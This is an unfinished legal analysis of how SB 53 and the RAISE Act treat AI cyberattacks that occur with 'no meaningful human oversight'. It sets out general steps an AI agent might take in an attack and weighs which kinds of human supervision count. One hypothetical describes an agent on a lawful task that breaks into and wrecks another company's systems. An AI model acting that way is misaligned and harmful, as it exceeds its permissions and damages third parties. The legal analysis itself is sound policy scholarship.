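# The "no meaningful human oversight" condition on cyberattacks in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

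## What the two laws say about cyberattacks

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state laws on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. They mainly require the companies that build these models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Most of these duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which includes a cyberattack only when an AI model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This oversight condition raises a difficulty because a person is usually behind a hacking campaign, even when software does nearly all the work.

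California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's legislature passed a first RAISE Act in 2025, and on March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that revises an existing law. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes that amendment as the final version. The amendment replaced the whole article created by the 2025 law with a new one, much of it in California's words, so summaries of the 2025 text are a poor guide to the current law. The new article takes effect on January 1, 2027.

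### Who the laws cover

Both laws regulate developers of "frontier models". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training that a developer adds to an earlier model. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have the heaviest duties. Illinois Senate Democrats, describing a similar law with the same thresholds, give the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude as examples.

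New York uses the same thresholds, but the New York Legislature's *S. 8828* covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, along with the Empire AI consortium, a research-computing project. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened, with a deadline of January 1, 2027.

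These lists do not mention hackers. The definition of catastrophic risk determines what the model's developer must assess, publish and report. A person who breaks into a company's network with an AI model's help may well commit a crime, but under other statutes, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not change. Whether an attack meets the oversight condition therefore does not affect the attacker's guilt.

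### The definition, piece by piece

A catastrophic risk can exist before anything has gone wrong. It must be "foreseeable and material", terms that neither law defines, and it must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Storage includes keeping a model on a server where thieves could copy it, and use includes running a model only for the company's own staff.

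The developer's activity must then "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only or main cause. For example, a developer's release of a model can contribute to an attack that also involved a hacker's malice and a victim's weak passwords. Whether a contribution is large enough to be material is a matter of judgment, because the text sets no threshold.

Under both laws, a cyberattack must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Skadden, 2026) gives New York's threshold as 100 people, but the signed text has "more than fifty". Most cyberattacks kill nobody, so the money threshold will usually be the relevant one. Property includes intangible property, which could cover things like data and digital funds. A fall in the value of equity does not count, so a drop in a hacked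 company's share price adds nothing to the total. Neither law mentions lost sales or the wages of the people who rebuild the systems. Those costs can make up much of the bill after a big attack, and it is not obvious that either is "damage to, or loss of, property".

All of this harm must arise from "a single incident". Six hundred unrelated thefts of $2 million each would not meet the $1 billion threshold, even though they total $1.2 billion, because each is a separate incident. It is less clear whether a single campaign that used one piece of malicious software against 600 companies would count as one incident, because neither statute has a rule for counting them.

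Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", where the conduct is either a cyberattack or an act that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Theft here includes theft by false pretense, which is roughly getting property by lying. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

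In that item, the oversight condition attaches to "conduct" and comes before the sentence divides into cyberattacks and crimes, so it governs both. A ransomware attack, in which the attacker locks up a victim's files and demands payment, might be both a cyberattack and extortion, and the condition applies either way. Skadden's paraphrase also applies the lack of oversight to both cyberattacks and the other crimes. The comparison to a human offender applies only to the crimes, so a cyberattack doesn't have to match any particular offence.

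The neighbouring items have no such condition. The weapons item assumes that a person is involved, since "assistance" must be given to someone. The item on evading control names the developer and the user as the people whose control matters. The oversight condition uses only the word "human", without specifying whether that means the developer's employee, the customer who runs the model, or the criminal using it against a victim.

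Three exclusions apply to the whole definition. It does not cover information from a model if anyone could already find it in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. It also does not cover lawful activity of the federal government, or harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The last exclusion mostly repeats the contribution test, but it has some use in hacking cases, where an attacker may run a dozen ordinary programs alongside one AI model.

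### Undefined words and small differences

SB 53's main chapter defines twelve terms and New York's article defines sixteen, but neither defines "cyberattack", "meaningful", "oversight", "intervention" or "supervision". The word "oversight" appears once more in both laws, where large developers must describe how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use, but that passage doesn't define it either. No court is known to have interpreted the clause.

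New York's clause has the same wording as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two definitions of catastrophic risk as the same, and a comparison of the enacted texts confirms this, apart from the paragraph numbering and New York's spelling out of "fifty", which California writes as a numeral. The text around the clause differs more. California's act opens with legislative findings, including a concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks from both malicious use and malfunction, "including artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". New York's matching finding ends at the words "catastrophic risks" and gives no examples. California's act also says it should be construed liberally to carry out its purposes, and New York's new article has no such instruction.

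California uses the clause twice, with the same oversight condition each time. The second use is in the Labor Code's protections for employees who report dangers, where the definition refers to any "foundation model", the laws' term for a general-purpose model of any size.

The states also differ in who could clarify the oversight condition. The New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's identical version of the amendment, lets the new office adopt rules to implement the article. The office could presumably use that power to explain what meaningful oversight is. SB 53 contains no comparable general power. It requires California's Department of Technology to review some definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only those of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definition of "catastrophic risk" is not included, so the review might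 never address a problem with the oversight condition.

Illinois has now adopted the same clause on cyberattacks, word for word, in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315 and leaves the same terms undefined. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, shortens the clause to "an unsupervised cyberattack", which omits "meaningful", the word that most of the argument is about. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its requirement to publish a safety framework starts a year later.

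Further legislation may follow. In New York, StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a late October 2026 bill that would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years and require independent examiners to check their risk assessments. In California, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists a September 2026 executive order that directed state agencies to draft recommendations on stronger rules, including wider incident reporting. The governor's office released next steps on November 18 in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 53 remains the main California law in force on frontier models.

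Several duties rely on the definition of catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, summarize their assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Frontier developers must also report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. One of the four kinds of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. California's protections for employees who raise concerns also rely on the definition.

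### AI agents and the people who direct them

Legislators wrote about a model "engaging in conduct", which an AI agent can do but a chatbot that only answers questions hardly can. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run in a loop. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. This can repeat thousands of times without a person typing anything.

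In a cyberattack, the loop might begin with the agent scanning a company's network for machines that face the internet. If it finds one with an old flaw, it can write a short program to exploit the flaw and get in. Once inside, it can search for passwords, use them to reach other machines, work out which ones hold valuable data, and copy or destroy what it finds. Human hackers follow much the same sequence, but here the model can make the decisions that a human attacker would otherwise make at each step.

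How much a person contributes depends on how the loop is set up. In the tightest arrangement, the agent waits for a person's approval before every action. In a looser one, the agent keeps going unless a person watching it steps in. That person's influence depends on paying attention and reacting in time, which is hard when an agent issues several commands a second. In the loosest arrangement, a person may have started the agent, but nobody watches it after that, and it runs until it finishes or fails. Engineers often refer to these arrangements as having a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop.

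Real setups don't fit neatly into these categories. One person might approve every command without reading any of them. Another might check in only three times during a week-long operation, but study the results for an hour each time and change the plan. Counting approvals would rank the first person as the closer supervisor, which seems wrong. What the person understands, and whether a refusal would change what happens next, matter at least as much as how often the agent asks for approval.

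### Five cases

Five hypothetical attacks illustrate these differences. Each one hits a large payments company and causes $1.2 billion in property damage through stolen funds, erased data and ruined equipment, but nobody is hurt. In every case, the model is a frontier model from a large frontier developer, the risk was foreseeable, the developer's release of the model materially contributed to the harm, everything happened in one incident, and none of the exclusions applies. The attacks differ only in human involvement and are ordered from the most to the least.

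1. A hacker asks a model for attack code that is not available elsewhere. The model writes it. The hacker then runs the code personally, choosing the moment and the machines, and the model never touches the company's network.
2. A hacker points an agent at the company. The agent works out each step and proposes it, and the hacker reads every proposal and approves it before the agent acts.
3. A hacker points an agent at the company and approves only a handful of stages, such as the move from scanning to breaking in, and later the move from stealing data to erasing it. Between those approvals the agent issues thousands of commands on its own.
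4. A person gives an agent the company's name, orders it to do as much damage as it can, and walks away. The person sees nothing more until the attack is over.
5. A business gives an agent a lawful task, for instance to work out why payments from its customers keep failing. Nobody asks for an attack or wants one. The agent breaks into the payments company in pursuit of the task and wrecks its systems along the way.

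Somebody wants the damage in cases 1 to 4, but not in case 5. Case 3 covers a wider range of situations than the others, since the hacker's few approvals could be careful decisions or reflexive clicks.

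## The reading that leaves out hacking directed by people

On the narrow reading, an attack does not meet the oversight condition if a person really directs it, even if that person is a criminal. If a gang steered an AI agent through a bank's network, the attack would not count toward the developer's catastrophic risk, however much the bank lost. No court or agency is known to have adopted this reading. The grammatical arguments for it are based on the statute's wording. The drafting history adds support, but mostly on whether a model that merely helps a hacker is covered.

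### What the model itself has to do

The oversight condition matters only if the model is "engaging in conduct" that is itself the cyberattack. In case 1, the model's conduct is writing attack code, and the hacker carries out the attack by running it.

SB 53 has no aiding-and-abetting rule for a model that helps with a cyberattack, and treating code-writing as part of the attack would require one. Criminal law needs such a rule to punish a getaway driver for robbery, because the driver hasn't personally taken anything from anyone.

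The words "materially contribute" only connect the developer to the harm, so they don't support wider coverage. Later in the same sentence, the law also requires the incident to involve the model "doing" one of the three listed things. A developer could therefore contribute a great deal to the damage in case 1 without creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

The gap looks deliberate because the item on weapons covers models that give a person "expert-level assistance", while the item on cyberattacks has no similar language. Courts usually presume that such a difference between neighbouring provisions is intentional. The presumption is modest, since legislators often assemble bills in a hurry, but an earlier version of SB 53 used the word "assist" for cyberattacks, which makes an accident less likely.

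### Whose oversight counts

An agent that breaks into a network itself is clearly engaging in conduct, so the outcome in cases 2 to 5 depends on the oversight condition. Here the narrow reading relies on the word "human", which also covers a thief. If legislators had wanted to count only oversight by the company or an authorized customer, they could have named those people, as they did in the item on evading control.

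The ordinary meaning of "oversight", "supervision" and "intervention" favours the narrow reading. The first two words describe watching and controlling what someone else does, whatever the purpose, so a gang leader can supervise a burglary. "Intervention" suggests good motives even less. It may still sound odd to say that a criminal supplies "oversight" or "supervision", because people often use those words for someone who keeps a system safe, and this objection has some force in a safety statute.

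The word "no" also supports this reading. Conduct with no oversight, intervention or supervision lacks all three, so an attack falls outside the condition if a person supplies any one of them in a meaningful form. A hacker who never watches the agent's commands but stops it twice to change the plan has intervened, even if nobody could call that supervision. Most readers would take "meaningful" to apply to all three nouns, since an adjective in front of a list normally covers the whole list. If it applied only to "oversight", the law would be narrower still, because any intervention at all would take an attack outside the condition.

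The narrow reading also gives the definition a sensible structure. The weapons item covers people who misuse a model's help. The other two cover models that cause harm without a person in charge, either because nobody is supervising them or because they have escaped their supervisor's control. These two items overlap, but neither is redundant. In case 5, the agent might attack the payments company unsupervised without evading anyone's control, because it stayed within every permission the business gave it.

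The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", which would presumably include military and intelligence hacking. People normally command those operations, so if human command already kept an attack outside the definition, the exclusion would rarely be needed for cyberattacks. It would still matter for weapons research and for any autonomous system that the government runs, so it counts only slightly against the narrow reading.

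### Whether the condition applies only to the crimes

Someone could respond to these arguments by claiming that the oversight condition limits only the second half of its item, which covers murder, assault, extortion and theft. Any cyberattack that a model carried out would then count, whether or not a person supervised it. This reading has some appeal because earlier drafts of the bill listed cyberattacks as a separate item and applied an autonomy requirement only to crimes. Perhaps the drafters merged the two items to save space without noticing that the requirement now covered both.

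The "no meaningful human oversight" condition comes before "either", so it applies to cyberattacks as well as to the listed crimes. To limit it to the crimes, a court would have to move it after "or", where the drafters put only the requirement that the conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it.

Under the last-antecedent rule, a canon of interpretation, a qualifying phrase usually applies only to the words just before it. Here those words are "engaging in conduct", which both halves of the provision share, so the rule doesn't support the argument.

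California's instruction to construe the act liberally doesn't help much either. It can lead a court to choose the wider of two meanings the words allow, but it doesn't let a court reorder the words. Courts sometimes correct obvious drafting mistakes, but they want strong evidence of a mistake, and New York and Illinois have since enacted the clause in the same order. So this objection to the narrow reading fails. Even if it succeeded, case 1 still wouldn't be covered, because the model in that case hasn't carried out an attack.

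### How the wording changed

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. From an early stage, SB 1047 treated cyberattacks separately from crimes that a model commits on its own. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version lists two hazards, each with a threshold of $500 million in damage: damage "through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure", such as power grids, and damage by a model that "autonomously engages" in conduct that would be criminal if a human did it. Both were listed as harms that someone could use the model "to enable", so the cyberattack item plainly covered human hackers.

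According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), legislators amended SB 1047 ten times before sending it to Governor Gavin Newsom. The final text covered a model that conducted a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or gave "precise instructions" for one. A separate item on crimes applied when a model acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

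SB 53 started out with a similar division. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on July 16, sets out the text of July 8. That version defined a "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to do any of four things. One was to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human involvement. Another was to commit certain crimes "with limited human intervention". Wiener agreed to many amendments at the hearing, including a cut in the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50, but none changed the wording on cyberattacks.

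LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists further amendments on July 17, September 2 and September 5. The table shows how the relevant wording changed in both states.

| Version | Cyberattacks | Crimes by a model | Where the limit on human involvement applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early 2024 | Damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Model "autonomously engages" in the conduct | Crimes only |
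| SB 1047, final text, August 2024 (vetoed) | Model conducts an attack on critical infrastructure or gives precise instructions for one | "Limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Crimes only |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | No separate item, so an attack counts only if it would be a crime | "No meaningful human intervention" | Crimes, including any cyberattack that qualifies as one |
| SB 53, July 8 and July 17, 2025 | "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack" | "Limited human intervention" | Crimes only |
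| SB 53, September 2, 2025 | Wording not quoted in the Assembly floor analysis | Wording not quoted | Unclear |
| SB 53, September 5, 2025 (signed September 29) | Model engages in conduct that is a cyberattack | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Cyberattacks and crimes |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 amendment | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Cyberattacks and crimes |

The change in SB 53 probably came with the September 5 amendments, which replaced most of the bill's older structure. The Assembly floor analysis of the September 2 version, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), still describes that structure, with "safety and security protocols" and reports to the Attorney General.

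Legislators dropped "assist" and, at the same time, put cyberattacks under a limit that had applied only to crimes. They also replaced wording about what a model has the capacity to do with wording about an incident in which it is "doing" something. This last change strengthens the argument that the model itself must carry out the attack.

The change from "limited" to "no meaningful" matters just as much, because a modest human role that was compatible with coverage under the old wording can rule it out under the new. Suppose a hacker steps in three times during a week-long operation and redirects the agent each time. A person could fairly describe that as limited human intervention, so it would have met the July test for crimes. It is much harder to describe it as no meaningful intervention. Case 3 looks much like this example.

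The July 8 text counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which the enacted text shortens to "a single incident". The July wording would have made it easier for a state official to add up the losses from 600 related break-ins in a campaign against many victims.

### Where the phrase came from

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 is a likely source for "no meaningful". Its definition of critical harm covered weapons and, separately, an AI model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. California's final phrase seems to combine that wording with the three nouns in SB 1047 ("oversight", "intervention" and "supervision"). New York then adopted the combined phrase in its 2026 amendment.

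The timing fits, and the Assembly committee's staff knew about the New York bill, because the July analysis has a section comparing the two bills and a reference to New York's text. But that section doesn't attribute any of the definition to New York, and says only that both bills "similarly define" the risks. The drafters could also have found the word "meaningful" elsewhere, since "meaningful human control" and similar phrases were common in debates about AI and autonomous weapons long before either bill.

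If California did borrow from New York, that somewhat supports the narrow reading. Under New York's 2025 text, a cyberattack counted only if the model committed it without meaningful human intervention, and no separate item covered hacking that people directed. But under the same text, harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" could still count if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it and the person's conduct was foreseeable. New York's drafters therefore didn't treat every human wrongdoer as a reason to excuse the developer, although this rule may have been aimed mainly at people who build weapons.

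### Who asked for the change

The public record doesn't identify who was responsible for the new limit on cyberattacks. According to CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener told the committee on September 11 that he had worked with "stakeholders including the administration" on the latest amendments. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said the amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Wiener went through the main changes, including the revenue threshold, the penalties and the confidential reports on internal use, but neither he nor anyone else at the hearing mentioned the cyberattack limit.

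A second staff analysis for that hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), gives a general motive: legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Its list of changes includes "narrowing and refining various definitions", but its only example is the merger of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". It does not explain why legislators removed "assist" or why cyberattacks now counted only if they lacked meaningful human oversight.

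The opposition's letters don't discuss hackers who use a model as sold. The same analysis quotes a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complain about trade secrets, whistleblower rules, penalties and the focus on large companies. Their closest point is a request to free developers from responsibility for models that unrelated parties have substantially modified.

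Chamber of Progress, another industry group, came closer to asking for an autonomy requirement but did not ask for one. In a letter quoted in the September 2 floor analysis, the group called the definition of catastrophic risk "vague and overreaching" and objected that it covered harm "potentially due to misuse or malicious inputs". An amendment that excluded attacks by human users would have answered part of that complaint. The group also objected to the item on models evading human control, which survived, and to a $100 million compute-cost threshold. That threshold does not appear in the analysis's own account of the bill, so the group may have been writing about an older draft.

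Legislators had little time to notice any of this. LegiScan dates the amendments to Friday, September 5, and the committee hearing to the following Thursday. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1, the full Assembly passed it the next day, and the Senate agreed to the changes on September 13. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), written for that Senate vote, describes catastrophic risks only as events causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A senator who relied on it would not have learned that the bill treated supervised and unsupervised cyberattacks differently.

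This silence is weak evidence against the narrow reading. If legislators had decided to exclude nearly all hacking by human criminals, one might expect someone to have mentioned it. But bills often change substantially in their last week without anyone discussing the details, and the words legislators voted on are the law whether or not they discussed them.

### What deleted words prove in California

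California courts start with the words of a statute. They generally stop there if the words are clear, and turn to the bill's history if the text has more than one reasonable meaning. The absence of "assist" from the cyberattack item is fairly clear from the text alone, but the meaning of "no meaningful" oversight isn't, so a court would probably look at the history to interpret it.

Once a court considers a bill's history, earlier drafts can be strong evidence of what the law means. In *Rich v. State Board of Optometry* (1965), the California Court of Appeal said that when legislators reject a specific provision from an earlier version of a bill, the rejection is "most persuasive" evidence that courts should not read the provision back into the act. A court that restores the effect of words legislators removed is undoing their choice.

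For "assist", the rule strongly supports the narrow reading. The July bill covered a model that only helped with a cyberattack, and the enacted law has no such words, so a court should hesitate to treat help as enough. It seems unlikely that the drafters cut "assist" just because the definition already required the developer to "materially contribute" to the harm. They left "assistance" in the weapons item, where it would have been just as repetitive.

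The rule is much less useful for attacks that an agent carries out under a person's direction. In cases 2, 3 and 4 the model conducts the attack, and legislators never deleted a provision on directed attacks from any version of SB 53. They added a condition instead. They must have meant it to exclude something, but the deletion of "assist" cannot show how much human involvement is "meaningful". The replacement of "limited" is better evidence of that, because fewer attacks would meet the new test.

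SB 1047 is weaker evidence than the July version of SB 53. In *Dyna-Med v. Fair Employment and Housing Commission* (1987), the California Supreme Court said that unpassed bills have little value as a guide to legislative intent. SB 1047 did pass the legislature, but it never became law, and it imposed different and heavier duties. A lawmaker who wanted wide coverage in SB 1047 might have accepted less in SB 53 for reasons unrelated to hacking. SB 1047 mainly shows that the drafters knew of a ready-made way to cover human-directed cyberattacks.

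Other parts of the record weigh against this reading. At the September 11 hearing, six days after the amendment, a legislator asked Wiener for the worst scenarios he had in mind. Wiener's examples included models that would "make it easier" to take down banks or the power grid, which sounds like help for a human attacker. California courts give little weight to one legislator's understanding of a bill, even its author's, as the state Supreme Court explained in *California Teachers Association v. San Diego Community College District* (1981). Still, the remark is some evidence against the claim that the legislature set out to exclude people who use AI to hack.

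The committee's September analysis is in principle better evidence, because courts consult such documents, but it is mixed. It warns that "malicious entities", including attackers backed by foreign states, could use frontier models for large attacks, which suggests that human-directed hacking was still a concern. It also ties the listed dangers to models' ability to work with "minimal or no human prompting", which fits a focus on autonomy. Both passages appear almost word for word in the July analysis, written when the bill still covered a model that merely assisted. Staff seem to have carried them over, so neither passage can explain a change made after July.

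The act's finding about "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" has the same problem. That phrase most naturally describes people who hack with AI, and it appears in a sentence that mentions malicious uses. The California Legislature kept the example in the enacted findings, although it softened the introduction from "growing evidence" of catastrophic risks in the July text to "concern" about them. Findings can help a court choose between two plausible meanings, and this one is a real point against the narrow reading. It doesn't help with "assist", because the operative words there leave little ambiguity.

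A New York court would have a different history to consider, because New York never had a version with "assist in a cyberattack". Its 2025 text did cover conduct amounting to "solicitation or aiding and abetting" of a crime, and the 2026 amendment removed that. This resembles California's removal of "assist", but the New York court would be asking what its own legislators meant when they adopted a finished clause from another state. California's drafting choices would be only indirect evidence of that.

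### The narrow reading and the five cases

Case 1 is not covered. The hacker runs the code, so the model does not engage in a cyberattack, and the deletion of "assist" removes the obvious argument that helping the hacker is enough. The oversight condition therefore does not need to be considered. This is the narrow reading's most secure result, and it would hold even if the rest of the reading were wrong.

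Case 2 also fails to meet the condition, for a different reason. The agent carries out the attack, but the hacker must read and approve each step before the agent can take it, which is about as close as supervision can be. Case 2 could meet the condition only if oversight by responsible people were the only kind that counted, and the word "human" hardly supports that limit.

The narrow reading also excludes case 3, though with less certainty. The hacker chooses the victim and decides when the agent may break in and when it may start erasing data. Those decisions change what happens, and any one of the three kinds of human involvement is enough to exclude a case. The hacker still directs the attack even if the agent runs thousands of unsupervised commands between approvals. The argument is much weaker if the hacker clicks "approve" without looking, because the hacker's involvement may then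 not be "meaningful".

Supporters of the narrow reading could disagree about case 4. A person picked the victim and ordered the damage, and the widest version of the reading counts that as enough direction. The attack was a human project from the start, and the agent was the means of carrying it out. Saying it had no meaningful human involvement would seem to ignore the person who ordered it.

But the statute lists oversight, intervention and supervision, not "involvement" or "direction", and the listed terms ordinarily describe what a person does while something is happening. An employer who gives an instruction on Monday and then leaves the country has not supervised the work on Tuesday. In case 4, the person sees nothing and changes nothing after the first order. The committee's phrase "minimal or no human prompting" also seems to include a model that works from a single instruction. The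 narrow reading is strongest if it goes no further than case 3, and case 4 probably meets the oversight condition.

Case 5 meets the condition on any version of the narrow reading, provided nobody at the business was following what the agent did. No person ordered or guided the attack, and the agent itself broke into the payments company. The proviso matters because the condition is about oversight rather than intention. If an employee had watched the agent's commands as they ran, understood them, and let them continue, that would have been oversight, though very bad oversight. The attack could then fall outside the condition even though nobody had wanted it.

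## The reading that includes attacks a person only sets in motion

On the broad reading, a person who only sets an agent's goal, or who approves its steps without real review, does not provide meaningful oversight. If a gang told an agent which bank to attack and then left it unattended, the attack would meet the "no meaningful human oversight" condition. No court or agency appears to have adopted this reading either. Its best support is the word "meaningful", which legislators left undefined but regulators have had to explain in other areas of law.

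### What "meaningful" adds

Courts try to give every word of a statute some effect. Without "meaningful", the clause would require "no human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and a single click might be enough to exclude an attack. If "meaningful" has any effect, some attacks must meet the condition even though a person did something that looks like oversight. Supporters of the narrow reading can accept that, so the dispute is about how much a person has to do before an attack is excluded.

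Rapid approval is the clearest example of involvement too slight to be meaningful oversight. Suppose an agent asks for approval of every command and sends 5,000 requests in an hour. A hacker who approves them all spends about 0.7 seconds on each, which is too little time to read most commands, let alone work out what they will do to an unfamiliar network. The log would contain 5,000 human approvals, but a script that approved every request would have produced the same attack. A careful supervisor might also approve everything, so the absence of refusals doesn't prove much. Whether the person would have noticed and stopped an unwanted step matters more.

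A person who names a target and leaves does nothing while the attack is under way. In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted an international report that describes AI agents as making plans to achieve goals and acting "with little to no human oversight". Somebody normally gives such an agent its goal, so setting a goal is not oversight in this usage. The committee also warned that attackers could use models to "initiate" large-scale attacks, a word that fits a person who starts an attack better than one who runs it.

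This evidence is modest. The passage on agents is stock text that the same committee had used in its July analysis of a different bill. It shows how committee staff used the word "oversight" but not what legislators intended when they rewrote the cyberattack item.

The committee was more helpful on why the bill singles out these dangers. It relied on "marginal risk", the danger beyond what society already accepts from older tools such as search engines. The committee explained that a large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, but a frontier model can write the malicious code and find the weaknesses by itself. This risk is greatest when an unskilled person starts an agent whose work they could not follow even if they tried. A reading that excluded the attack because this person ordered it would leave out much of the danger the committee described.

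California's instruction to construe the act liberally also has more force here than in the argument over word order, because "meaningful" can reasonably have a stricter or a looser sense. The instruction favours the one that better serves the law's purpose.

### How other rules test human involvement

European data protection law has dealt for years with human approval that is only a formality. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The refusal of an online loan application is a typical example. If a bank has an employee click "confirm" on every refusal its software produces, European regulators still treat those refusals as solely automated when the employee has no real influence on them. For the review to count, the employee needs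 the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant information. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which treated a credit agency's computer-generated score as an automated decision in its own right when a lender relies heavily on it.

California's privacy regulations are the closest match. They give consumers rights when a business uses "automated decisionmaking technology" for significant decisions about them, such as those on jobs, housing or loans. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains how the agency narrowed that term. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially helped a person decide. The final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and the agency defined substantial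 replacement as use "without human involvement".

The agency then specified that human involvement requires a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review that output along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A manager who signs a computer's list of people to dismiss without knowing how the computer ranked them would fail this test, even with full power to reject the list.

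SB 53 has a similar history, since its drafters replaced "limited" human intervention with "no meaningful" oversight. The agency's board adopted the regulations on July 24, 2025, six weeks before that amendment, and the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* confirms that they passed state legal review. No known record links the two texts. But the regulations show that a rule can cover only cases without human involvement and still not treat token involvement as human involvement, even without the word "meaningful", which SB 53 includes.

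Both privacy tests apply fairly well here, although the requirement of authority rarely affects the result, because a hacker can nearly always stop an agent they are running. The result therefore depends on the hacker's knowledge and attention. An attack might meet the condition if a novice started it, but not if an expert was following along. This difference makes some sense, because the novice depended more on the model.

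The comparison has two weak points. First, a loan refusal is one decision, while an attack may involve thousands, and the privacy rules don't settle which of those decisions a person must be able to change. Second, privacy regulators are strict partly because businesses have a reason to fake human review. A hacker has no such reason, and probably doesn't know or care whether an attack counts toward a developer's catastrophic risk.

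SB 833, a 2025 California bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, described oversight in more practical terms. It would have required state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure, such as energy and water systems, to set up a "human oversight mechanism". Under the proposed text, included in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), a person had to monitor the system in real time and approve any plan or action before the system carried it out. If prior approval would substantially disrupt operations, the agency could review the system's actions periodically instead, but the text made no similar exception to real-time monitoring.

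The committee considered SB 833 and SB 53 on the same day, July 16, 2025, so its members had seen a detailed description of human oversight before SB 53 gained its undefined phrase. LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) shows that the Assembly Appropriations Committee postponed SB 833's hearing on August 29, 2025, and lists the bill as still pending there.

A hacker who walks away fails every part of SB 833's description, and one who approves a few stages but sees nothing in between fails the monitoring requirement. But the bill set a standard for doing oversight well, whereas the oversight condition depends on whether there was any meaningful oversight at all. A water-system operator who looked away for an hour might have broken SB 833's rule and still have provided meaningful oversight that day. The option of periodic review also suggests that occasional checks can be a real part of oversight. SB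 833 is therefore more useful for showing what clearly counts as meaningful oversight than for finding the minimum.

Of these comparisons, only weapons policy involves a person overseeing an attack. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have preferred this wording to "meaningful human control", which many campaigners and some other governments favour. A 2018 US government paper explained that human judgment can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

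The directive's definitions are more helpful than its general standard. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. Some "fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous even though nobody guides them after launch.

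This comparison gives the broad reading mixed support in case 4. The person there chose the victim, much as a missile's operator does, and the directive treats that choice as important. But a missile's operator also knows roughly what the missile will do on arrival. When someone gives an agent a company's name, the agent decides which machines to attack, how to get in and what to destroy. That puts it closer to a weapon sent into an area to find its own targets.

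### Three nouns after "no"

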